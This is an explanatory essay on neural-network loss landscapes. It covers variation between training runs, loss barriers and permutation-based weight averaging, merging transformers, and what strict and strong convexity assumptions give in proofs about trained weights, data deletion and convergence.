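There is good evidence that separate training runs reach about the same accuracy, so one could argue that the differences between them don't matter much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone produces nearly as much spread as both together. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of the same model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks.

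But networks with the same average loss or accuracy can make very different predictions. Two classifiers that are each 84% accurate can disagree on up to 32% of examples if they make their mistakes on different ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also found that combining the predictions of several runs lowers the loss, which could not happen if the runs computed the same function.

Averages can also hide differences on individual benchmarks. The three seeds that were within half a point of each other overall differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. The loss on Wikipedia text and accuracy on the common benchmark HellaSwag stayed fairly stable,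 so anyone who checked only those two would have missed the variation.

This affects research results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested whether language models learn faster if first trained on artificial bracket sequences, with three runs of each set-up. For many set-ups, the method helped in some runs and hurt in others, so a paper with one run of each could have reported either result. One set-up improved in all three runs.

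The claim is therefore reasonable for a user who cares about average performance on data like the test set. It fails for individual answers, for inputs unlike the training data, and for anyone trying to learn what a training method does from one run. Larger models may differ less between runs. The runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared agreed more as model size increased, but their largest model had 410 million parameters, and the results at 1.3 billion still show plenty of variation. This variation also makes it harder to tell how one training example affected a model, so some estimators of that effect average over several runs.

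## Averaging independently trained networks after aligning their units

The distance between two trained networks comes partly from the order of their hidden units and partly from differences in what they compute. To separate the two, researchers reorder one network's units to match the other's, average the weights and measure the loss. If the averaged network's loss is as low as the originals', unit order explains most of the distance. The method is also practical because the averaged network takes no more compute to run than either original.

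### The loss barrier

Let A and B be two weight settings, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest value of

L((1 - t)A + tB) - [(1 - t)L(A) + tL(B)].

Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the plain average of L(A) and L(B) instead, which gives the same barrier when the two losses are equal. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Most experiments measure L on test data.

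The barrier between any two minimisers of the two-weight example has a simple formula. Take (c, 1/c) and (d, 1/d), and let r = d/c. At a fraction t of the way, the product ab equals 1 + t(1 - t)(r + 1/r - 2), so the loss peaks at the midpoint and the barrier is

(r + 1/r - 2)² / 16.

For example, the barrier between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is 4.1. Reordering units cannot lower these barriers, but rescaling, with a sign flip where necessary, removes them.

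### From curved paths to one basin

The curve ab = 1 joins (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) with no rise in loss, but the loss rises along the straight line between them. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found such curves between large, separately trained networks. Garipov's group called this mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied straight lines, a stricter test. They copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. If they copied it late enough in training, a low-loss line connected the trained copies. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of this work that the line between networks with separate random starts usually crosses high loss.

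Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutation symmetry causes these barriers. If they are right, we can reorder the units of most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds so that no barrier remains between any two of these solutions. The landscape would then contain one nearly convex basin, repeated once for every ordering of the units.

Entezari and colleagues had mostly indirect evidence. They found that barriers between independently trained networks were statistically similar to barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same similarity would appear if barriers separated all solutions, whatever the order of their units. Entezari and colleagues also searched for good orderings by simulated annealing, but the search took days and lowered the barriers only modestly.

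### Matching the units of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues made the search fast enough to use on large networks. Their main method, weight matching, looks for the ordering of B's units that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering does not change the sum of squared weights, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the dot product of the two lists of weights.

Aligning the units is easy for networks with one hidden layer. The score for pairing unit i of A with unit j of B is the dot product of their incoming weights and biases plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is a linear assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it without trying all h! pairings.

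Suppose A is the |x| network with input weights (1, -1) and output weights (1, 1). B has input weights (-1.1, 0.9) and output weights (0.9, 1.1), so it computes 0.99|x|. The scores are:

| | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | -0.2 | 2.0 |
| A's second unit | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The method swaps B's units because swapping them gives a total of 4, while keeping their order gives 0. The average of A and the reordered B computes 0.9975|x|. Without the swap, the average outputs 0 for every positive input and a tenth of the right value for negative ones.

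Deeper networks are harder because a weight matrix between two hidden layers has its rows in the order of one layer and its columns in the order of the other. The best order for each layer therefore depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues solve the problem by alternation:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At each one, keep the other layers fixed, which leaves a linear assignment problem, and solve it.
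3. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

The procedure always stops, because no step lowers the total score and the number of orderings is finite, but it may not find the best ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof shows that the matching problem includes the quadratic assignment problem, the task of placing factories on sites when the cost of each placement depends on where the other factories are. Under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an ordering that reaches a fixed fraction of the best score.

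The alternation is quick, taking 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50. When Ainsworth and colleagues randomly reordered a network's units, a few passes recovered the exact original order. Repeating the passes also made the merged ResNet50 more accurate. It classified about 7% of ImageNet photographs correctly after one pass and 51% after the full procedure.

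Activation matching compares units by their activations instead of their weights. It runs both networks on the same training examples and pairs the units with the most similar activations. Each layer is then a separate linear assignment problem, so the method has no NP-hard step, but it needs data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried learning the ordering of units by directly lowering the averaged network's loss. This gave the lowest barriers of the three methods and took by far the most computing time.

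### Wide networks, ordinary networks and a counterexample

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching removed the barrier between independently trained ResNet20 networks 32 times as wide as the standard one. This was the first such result for this architecture.

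At the standard width, the barrier remained. On ImageNet, matching two standard ResNet50s removed 67% of the barrier. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) also report large barriers after matching ResNet20s at one and two times the standard width. These failures do not refute the conjecture, because the algorithms may have missed a good ordering and no one can check all the orderings of networks this large. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for realistically wide networks.

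The result also depends on how the networks are trained. Weight matching failed on networks early in training, and on MNIST networks trained using stochastic gradient descent with too low a learning rate or Adam with too high a learning rate.

Ainsworth and colleagues then built two perfect solutions that no reordering can connect. The task is to label points (x1, x2) in a square, with both coordinates between -1 and 1, as positive when x1 is negative and x2 is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both compute the same function on the square:

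-max(x1, 0) - max(-x2, 0).

Network A passes x1 through its first layer unchanged and cuts it off at zero in the second. It cuts off x2 in the first layer. Network B does the reverse. If we average the two without reordering their units, every weight in the first two layers cancels and the output is constant. B's hidden units can be ordered in only four ways, and none of them gives a straight path of low loss between the networks.

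This is a hidden symmetry of the kind found in deep ReLU networks, where a computation moves from one layer to another. The example disproves the claim that all good minima lie in one basin once we allow for reordering units, but not the conjecture, which covers only the solutions that training finds.

### Transformers

Transformers have further symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream and invertible changes inside each attention head, so reordering units and heads can remove only part of the mismatch between two runs. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rotations matter. They trained small vision transformers to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a six-layer language model in the style of GPT-2.

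| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The numbers are loss barriers. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts the transformation by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line between the two networks. Theus and colleagues found that this barely changed the orderings of the units and heads, and that nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

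Li and Shen extended the approach to much larger models. They also hold fixed the orderings that weight matching finds and learn the continuous symmetries, but they transform both networks instead of one. This makes the optimisation easier, although any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one network. The change lowered the barrier at 160 million parameters from 0.27 to 0.18.

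| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion models with different training data | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| Large vision transformer | 6.47 | 0.66 |

Li and Shen describe the barrier at 160 million parameters as near zero, though a rise of 0.18 in loss multiplies the perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) by about 1.2. The barrier does not depend on size alone, since it differs greatly between the two 7-billion-scale pairs. Ordinary weight matching did almost nothing at these scales. It lowered the barrier only to 6.04 at 160 million parameters and raised it slightly at 1 billion.

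The language-model barriers need some caution because Li and Shen used text from the same source, WikiText, both to learn the transformations and to measure the barriers. A symmetry transformation cannot change what the two original networks compute, but it does change every network between them, so the learning step can fit those in-between networks to WikiText. The perplexities suggest that this happened. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, perplexity is about 13 at both ends of the line and 9.7 a tenth of the way along it.

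The merged models did much worse on other tasks. At the midpoint of the 1-billion pair, the merged model scored 64% on a science quiz, against 84% for the original, and 37% on easy school science questions, against 57%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50%, the merged model scored 56% and the original 71%. Li and Shen treat these tests as preliminary and suggest that learning the transformations on more text might help.

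### Averaging without any matching

Researchers had explained the need for wide networks by noting that a wider layer has more possible orderings of its units, so a good one is more likely to exist. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that they could average very wide networks without reordering any units, as long as they adjusted the softmax temperature afterwards. This adjustment multiplies all the output scores by one positive number, which changes the confidence of the predictions, and therefore the loss, but not which class scores highest.

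The barriers below are measured at the midpoint, after this adjustment. The fully connected networks and VGG-11, an older image classifier, were 16 times as wide as standard, and ResNet20 was 32 times as wide.

| Network and data | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.013 | -0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
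| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four cases, weight matching made the barrier larger. Even a random reordering left the merged networks accurate. The weight-matching barrier for ResNet20 is also well above the zero that Ainsworth and colleagues reported at the same width. The two groups used different normalisation layers and different weight decay (0.003 against 0.0005), which may explain the gap.

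Adding a second hidden unit to the two-weight example shows how this can work. The network f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x has exact solutions at (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂. Each uses only one unit. Averaging them sets all four weights to 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5x, half the correct value. Doubling the output corrects this. Swapping the units of one solution before averaging would also remove the barrier, because it would make the two solutions identical.

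Ito and colleagues argue that wide networks behave like this. If each network's weights ignore the other's activity, the cross terms in the averaged network vanish:

½(W_A + W_B) × ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B),

where z is the activity entering a layer and W the layer's weights. If the ReLU units also treat the two networks' signals separately, layer ℓ of the averaged network outputs the sum of the two networks' outputs, shrunk by a factor of 2^ℓ. The final scores are then proportional to the average of the two networks' scores. So the merged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble, which is a pair of networks that both run on each input and pool their answers. The temperature adjustment undoes the shrinkage.

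The measurements support this account. In the widest networks, the merged network's scores pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. Most units were nearly silent, and the active units of the two networks overlapped little. The effect also depended on strong weight decay, which tends to produce weight matrices that use few directions. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet20.

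These results weaken the one-basin reading, because two networks can have a low barrier without being similar, as long as they interfere little with each other. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, searched for orderings that minimise interference between the networks instead of maximising their similarity. For VGG-11 at its standard width, the original networks classified 86.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The plain average got 60.9%, weight matching 80.4% and the new method 87.1%.

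The same approach can also merge networks that have learned different tasks. Ito and colleagues trained one ResNet20, at 16 times the standard width, on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, with both networks using the same five output labels. They added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinkage. The merged network reached 83% accuracy on all the images, compared with 80% for the ensemble. Because the two networks had different training data, there is no reason to expect them to be nearly identical, so a good merge here cannot be evidence that both runs found the same solution.

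The success of random reorderings also implies that the low-loss region around A is not convex, even after the temperature adjustment. If almost any ordering of B's units gives a low-loss line to A, then the region contains almost all of B's reordered copies. A convex region would also contain their average, in which all the units in a layer are identical. Each layer would then be equivalent to a single unit, which is far too little to classify photographs. The region can still be connected and very large.

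### Networks without permutation symmetry

Another way to test the role of permutation symmetry is to design networks without it. Lim and colleagues (2024) did this by freezing a different random selection of each unit's weights. Ziyin and colleagues (2025) added a fixed random number to every weight and scaled each one slightly differently. If permutation symmetry causes the barriers between independently trained networks, networks built in these ways should be easy to average without alignment. Bürgin and colleagues report that some of these designs give linear mode connectivity without alignment, but others do not.

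They attribute the difference to how much weight decay penalises a unit in each role. Suppose the |x| network adds fixed offsets to its two input weights, and weight decay penalises only the trainable part. The total input weights must be 1 and -1, in either order.

| Fixed offsets | Penalty with roles as the offsets suggest | Penalty with roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and -1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.01 and -0.01 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

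With large offsets, the first unit almost always takes the positive role, so two runs agree without any matching. With small offsets, the penalties are nearly equal and the random initialization determines the roles, as in an ordinary network. Neither architecture has an exact permutation symmetry. Bürgin and colleagues show that, in general, a unit's penalty is the distance between the weights it needs and its fixed offset, measured only along the directions the inputs use and weighted by the architecture's scaling factors.

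This means that a barrier between runs of an asymmetric network does not show that something other than reordering is to blame.

### Where averaging works in practice

Averaging is most dependable when the networks start from the same weights, which avoids the alignment problem. Practitioners often fine-tune a pretrained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights, which Wortsman and colleagues (2022) called model soups. Kiss and colleagues describe the method as a way to improve accuracy and robustness with less computation than an ensemble. The copies inherit the same ordering of units, and fine-tuning usually moves them too little to change it. Stochastic weight averaging, an older technique, averages weights from different points in a single training run.

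A shared start does not guarantee success, as the barriers between Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT show.

Federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains one model on many devices without collecting their data. A server sends out the current weights, each device trains on its own data for a while, and the server averages the results. All devices start each round with the same weights, so their units stay in roughly the same order. If the devices train for too long between rounds, or on very different data, their networks can diverge, so some researchers align the units before averaging.

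Ainsworth and colleagues tested the extreme case of merging two networks with different initializations only once. They split CIFAR-100 into two halves drawn mostly from different classes and trained a ResNet20 on each. After weight matching, the merged network had lower test loss and better calibrated confidence than either original. But its accuracy was no higher, and it performed worse than an ensemble of the two or a single network trained on all the data.

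### How much convexity a zero barrier shows

A function is convex only if it is convex along every straight line. A barrier measurement covers one line and checks only that the loss never rises above its level at the ends, so the loss can still go up and down in between. Kiss and colleagues found this pattern in accuracy across 50 matched pairs of ResNet20 networks at 16 times the standard width. A tenth of the way from either end, accuracy was 0.18 points higher than at that end, then dropped towards the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain.

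Li and Shen's results show that the loss is not convex along the line between their two 6.9-billion-parameter models. The loss first falls by 0.31, then rises by 0.48 to the midpoint, falls by 0.47 and rises again, whereas a convex function cannot rise and then fall. The reported barrier is only 0.18 because it is measured from the ends of the line to the midpoint, not from the low points on either side.

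Zero loss along the line between two solutions does not imply that other pairs of solutions are connected this way, or that the two networks compute the same function. For example, the network abx + c, trained to output 1 at x = 1, has the solutions (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Every point on the line between them has a = 1 and b + c = 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line. But the line from (1, 1, 0) to a third solution, (2, 0.5, 0), has a loss barrier. The first two networks also compute different functions, x and the constant 1.

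A low barrier along a short line is especially weak evidence that the valley is straight. In the two-weight example, if the weights of two minimisers differ by a small fraction ε, the barrier between them is about ε⁴/16. For a difference of 1%, that is less than one billionth, far too small to measure, although the valley is as curved as before. Weight matching picks the copy of B closest to A, so it tends to choose lines on which the curvature has the least effect.

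The choice between training and test data also matters, because convergence proofs concern the training loss and most barriers are measured on test data. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks whose training losses were all zero to four decimal places. The merged network had a test loss of 0.073, lower than any of the five, whose test losses ranged from 0.111 to 0.153. But its training loss was 0.014, higher than all five, which would be impossible if the training loss were convex.

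Some experiments test more than a single line. Ainsworth and colleagues merged as many as 32 MNIST networks at once, which requires ordering each network's units in a single way that suits all the others. The interference-reducing method of Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai gave low loss across the triangle whose corners are the two networks and their sum, again after adjusting the temperature. These results are better evidence of a large region of good solutions, but a triangle is still a two-dimensional slice through a space with millions of dimensions.

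Constant loss along the straight line between two trained networks would also be evidence against a unique minimum. If networks A and B both have the lowest possible loss and the barrier between them is zero, every point on the line has the lowest loss too, which strict convexity rules out. So even if the one-basin conjecture were exactly true, the basin would have a flat floor.

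## What strict and strong convexity give a proof

Theorists often assume strict or strong convexity anyway, because it gives them six results about trained weights that are otherwise hard to get.

All six hold for the two-weight example if we freeze a at 1 and train only b. Take n training examples with input 1 and desired outputs y_1, ..., y_n. The loss is the average of (b - y_i)^2, so its second derivative is 2 everywhere and its only minimiser is the average of the desired outputs. Below, m and M are the smallest and largest eigenvalues that the Hessian of a loss has anywhere. In this example both are 2.

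### The weights become a function of the data

If a strictly convex loss has a minimiser, every training method that reaches the lowest loss ends at the same weights. The trained weights are then a function of the data, so we can prove results about them without considering the starting point, the step size or the optimiser. When a and b are both trained, however, the data determine only the product ab, and the individual values of a and b depend on how training went.

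Theorists use strict convexity to study what the weights would have been with different data. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that earlier analyses made this assumption so that each weighting of the training examples would have a single set of final weights.

The second result is a derivative for this function. Suppose the loss depends on a number ε, such as the desired output of one example, and write w(ε) for the minimiser. The gradient at w(ε) is zero for every ε. Differentiating that equation gives

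H w′(ε) + g = 0, so w′(ε) = -H⁻¹g,

where H is the Hessian at the minimiser and g is the rate at which the gradient changes with ε when the weights stay fixed. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the derivative exists if H is invertible. In the frozen example, raising one desired output gives H = 2 and g = -2/n, so b rises at the rate 1/n, as an average should. (If ε is the weight on one example, w′ is that example's influence function.)

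### Convergence at a fixed rate

The third result is a speed guarantee for gradient descent with step size 1/M. Because the curvature is at most M, each step lowers the loss by at least ||gradient||²/(2M). Because the curvature is at least m,

||gradient||² ≥ 2m × (L(w) - L*),

where L* is the lowest loss. Together these mean that each step multiplies the gap L(w) - L* by at most 1 - m/M. If M/m = 100, the gap shrinks by at least 1% per step, and a millionfold reduction takes about 1,400 steps. The second inequality is all that the proof takes from strong convexity, and some losses with many minimisers satisfy it too.

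*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) tabulates such guarantees. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/error, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps. With strong convexity and M/m = 100, the same improvement takes only about 230 additional steps.

Training can still be slow under strong convexity. If the frozen example has an added output bias c and uses the inputs 1 and 1.1, the network is bx + c and the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 4.2 and 0.0024. The number of steps that guarantees a millionfold reduction then rises to about 24,000.

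Jentzen and colleagues prove a version that does not assume convexity and holds inside a ball around one minimiser. The gradient's component pointing away from the minimiser must be at least c times the distance to it, and the gradient's length at most K times that distance. With a suitable step size, each step then multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 - (c/K)². If K/c = 100, about 138,000 steps are guaranteed to reduce the squared distance by a factor of a million. These conditions still allow only one minimiser in the ball.

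### A small loss gap means nearby weights

Strong convexity also turns a statement about loss into one about weights. If w* is the minimiser, then

||w - w*||² ≤ (2/m) × (L(w) - L*).

Proofs use this inequality because training stops before it reaches the minimum. In the frozen example, a loss 0.01 above the lowest puts b within 0.1 of its best value. In the version with a bias, where m is 0.0024, the same gap only tells us that the distance is at most 2.9. If we train both weights of the two-weight example, the inequality fails, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same loss but are about 9 apart.

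### Removing one example

The fifth result limits how much a single example can matter. Suppose that moving the weights a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Gr. Let w minimise the average loss L over all n examples, and let w′ minimise the average after we delete one. Going from w to w′ does not raise the average over the remaining examples, so it can raise L only through the deleted one, by at most (G/n)||w′ - w||. By the inequality of the fourth result, L rises by at least (m/2)||w′ - w||². Therefore

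||w′ - w|| ≤ 2G/(mn).

Suppose the frozen example has 99 desired outputs of 1 and one of 0. Deleting the 0 moves b from 0.99 to 1, a change of 0.01. Since b is between 0 and 1, G = 2, and the bound on this change is 0.02.

Replacing an example instead of deleting it doubles the bound, so the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(mn). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves a theorem of this kind. When the bound is small, the model cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones, because replacing an example hardly changes the loss on it. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) extends the bound to training that stops at a loss Δ above the minimum, which adds √(8G²Δ/m). It also points out that the slope bound G can hold only within a distance 2G/m of the minimiser, because a strongly convex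 loss gets steeper without limit.

The bound is useful only if m does not shrink as n grows. Suppose n - 1 examples are fitted exactly when a + b = 1, and one is fitted exactly when a = y. The average loss is strongly convex, and its only minimiser is (y, 1 - y). Changing y from 1 to 5 moves the solution from (1, 0) to (5, -4), however large n is, because m falls in proportion to 1/n. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a small change in one example can move the minimiser a long way when the loss is nearly flat along a valley.

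A common way to raise the strong convexity constant m by λ is to add the penalty (λ/2)||w||². *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) uses this penalty for losses with Lipschitz constant G = 1 and weights inside a ball of radius 1. The penalty then changes the objective by at most λ/2, and the stability bound becomes about 4/(λn). With n = 10,000 examples, setting λ = 0.028 makes both the maximum change and the stability bound about 0.014.

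The same reasoning underlies guarantees for deleting data. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) require that nobody be able to tell an edited model from one that never trained on the deleted example. Their method takes one Newton step, which moves the weights to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss on the remaining data. The gradient of that loss is then zero only if the step lands exactly on the weights that retraining would have found. Otherwise a small gradient remains, which could reveal the deleted example, so they hide it by adding a random linear term to the training loss.

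The argument fails without a unique minimiser, because a zero gradient no longer identifies the retrained weights. In the two-weight example, each finite step shrinks a² - b² by an amount that depends on the current error. So if a deleted example had changed those errors, its effect on a² - b² would remain even if the edit restored ab = 1 exactly.

### Averages do at least as well as the parts

The sixth result is the definition of convexity applied at the midpoint between two weight settings. The loss there is at most the average of the losses at the two settings. If the loss is m-strongly convex, it is below that average by at least m/8 times the squared distance between the settings.

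Proofs for stochastic gradient descent often use this to bound the loss at the average of all the weights visited in training. After T steps of size η, the expected loss there is at most

L* + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where D is the distance from the start to a minimiser and G² bounds the average squared length of the batch gradients. Any minimiser will do, because the proof only tracks the distance to one chosen point, so the bound survives when a convex loss has many minimisers.

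### Which result needs which assumption

| Result | Assumption on the whole loss | Does it hold near a local minimum whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues? |
|---|---|---|
| The data determine the weights | strict convexity, and that a minimiser exists | yes, for small changes to the loss |
| The weights have a derivative | strict convexity, and an invertible Hessian at the minimiser | yes |
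| Fixed convergence rate | strong convexity, and curvature of at most M | yes, once training is close enough |
| Small loss gap means nearby weights | strong convexity | yes, among nearby points |
| One example moves the weights by order 1/(mn) | strong convexity and bounded slopes | yes, if n is large and retraining returns to the same minimum |
| Averages do at least as well | convexity | yes, among nearby points |

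Schioppa and colleagues prove the local version of the derivative. Their proof assumes only that the Hessian is invertible at one point where the gradient is zero, but retraining may not end near that point.

The loss w^4 shows how little strict convexity gives without curvature. Its only minimiser is 0, where the second derivative is zero. Adding a small tilt -εw moves the minimiser to (ε/4)^(1/3), whose derivative at ε = 0 is infinite. A tilt of 0.001, about what one example in a thousand might contribute, moves it by 0.063. Gradient descent on w^4 slows down as it approaches 0, so the error doesn't shrink by a fixed factor at each step. A strict local minimum can also split in two when the loss changes slightly. For any positive ε, the loss w^4 - εw² has two minimisers, at ±√(ε/2).

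### Models with a strongly convex loss

Adding (λ/2)||w||² to any convex loss makes it strongly convex with m at least λ. Garrigos and Gower also prove that every strongly convex loss is a convex loss plus such a penalty. Ridge regression is linear regression with this penalty, so it is strongly convex. Without the penalty, linear regression is strongly convex only if no input column is a linear combination of the others.

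Logistic regression predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of the inputs. Its loss is convex but may have no minimiser. With one training example, which has input 1 and belongs to the positive class, the loss is log(1 + e^(-w)), where w is the weight. This loss falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. Adding a penalty of 0.005w² gives the loss a single minimiser near w = 3.4.

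The last layer of a deep network is also a linear model if the earlier layers stay fixed, as in the frozen two-weight example. With a convex loss and a penalty, training it is a strongly convex problem. A softmax layer needs the penalty because its shift symmetry leaves flat directions. Guo and colleagues used this to delete data from classifiers whose earlier layers had trained only on public data. On photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and in return the classifier could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to train the last layer. They offer no such method for deeper layers and list non-convex losses as "unsupported".

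### Why authors assume it for deep networks

Few authors believe that the loss of a deep network is convex. One reason to assume it anyway is that the convex case is easier to analyze first. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, begin with a loss that is "twice-differentiable and strictly convex" and say they will "explore relaxing these assumptions" later in the paper. Guo and colleagues "first study linear models with strongly convex regularization" before turning to deep networks.

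Others treat the assumption as a local approximation. Training often stops where the Hessian still has negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang replace the loss around the final weights with a convex quadratic and apply the theory to that. This can change the loss substantially. In the ResNet experiments of Schioppa and colleagues, weight decay was of order 0.0001 and the most negative eigenvalue was about -5, so weight decay was roughly 50,000 times too small to make the Hessian positive definite.

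A convex model also lets researchers check a method against a known answer. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining on logistic regression for handwritten digits. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) does the same for deletion, using logistic regression with a ridge penalty. When the number of weights p grows along with the number of examples, the error falls as p^(-0.5) after one Newton step and as p^(-1.5) after two. With ten times as many weights, the error is therefore about 3 times smaller after one step and about 32 times smaller after two. A method that fails such a check is unlikely to work on a deep network, but passing is weak evidence that it will, because the check doesn't test how the method handles flat directions.

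### Can these theorems mislead?

Critics argue that the local version of the assumption fails too. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, write, "Convexity is not the right framework for analysis of over-parameterized systems, even locally." The solutions of such a system usually form a curved surface, so the loss is not convex even in a small neighbourhood of a solution.

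The two-weight example confirms this. The determinant of its Hessian is 4(1 - p)(3p - 1), where p = ab. On the outer side of the valley, where p > 1, the determinant is negative, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. At (1.01, 1.01), the eigenvalues are about 4.12 and -0.04. The loss is not convex on any neighbourhood of (1, 1), because every such neighbourhood contains points with p > 1.

Liu and colleagues add that when a model has fewer weights than constraints, its loss is usually convex close to a minimum. Models with continuous symmetries are an exception. The two-weight network has a curve of minimisers however many examples it trains on, because its predictions depend only on the product ab. So having far more training tokens than weights doesn't guarantee that a language model's loss is convex near a minimum.

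Extra units have the same effect even when rescaling is impossible. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies networks of ReLU units with no separate output weights, trained to match a teacher network. If student and teacher have the same number of units, the loss is strongly convex around the global minima. With even one extra unit, every neighbourhood of a global minimum where the loss is differentiable contains a point at which the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) finds that the loss at a distance δ from a solution is of order δ² when the numbers of units are equal, but can be as small as order δ³ with an extra unit, which makes the Hessian at the solution singular.

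A bound such as 2G/(mn) then gives no information, because m is zero. A reader who applies the conclusion anyway may wrongly expect retraining to return to nearly the same weights. Jentzen and colleagues warn in the preface to their book that their standard convergence analyses are almost always too restrictive for training neural networks. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) says that classical convex theory gives no guidance on learning-rate schedules, the plans for changing the step size during training.

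The evidence against the critics is strong on learning-rate schedules. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the shape of a bound on the final loss of stochastic gradient descent for convex problems with the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model. The bound reproduced the sudden drop in loss when the step size starts to fall at the end of training. It also predicted that the best step size shrinks as one over the square root of the training length.

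They then used the bound to choose a schedule. Under the theory, a run extended to twice its length should use 52.5% of its earlier step size. This change lowered the validation loss by about 0.01, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 6% more training. They write of the match itself, "At this point we have no explanation". The theory covers stochastic gradient descent, but they trained the language models with AdamW.

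Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, tested the same bound on image classifiers and language models with several optimisers. They fitted its constants to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, and the fit explained at least 95% of the variation in the loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) builds on this work by using the square-root rule to adapt a step size tuned on short runs to longer ones.

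This evidence supports convex theory as a guide to how the loss falls. It doesn't support the results about where the weights end up, because the bound does not use them. Bu and colleagues note that the proof does not even need convexity everywhere. Two conditions on the training path can replace it. The first is that, at each point w on the path,

L(w) - L* ≤ (w - w*) · gradient at w

for one minimiser w*. The second is the same inequality between any two points on the path, with the other point and its loss in place of w* and L*. In the two-weight example, gradient flow from (0.6, 0.6) satisfies both conditions all the way to (1, 1), although the loss is not convex. From (0.5, 0.5) it still satisfies the first, but it breaks the second near the start, where the loss along the path curves downwards.

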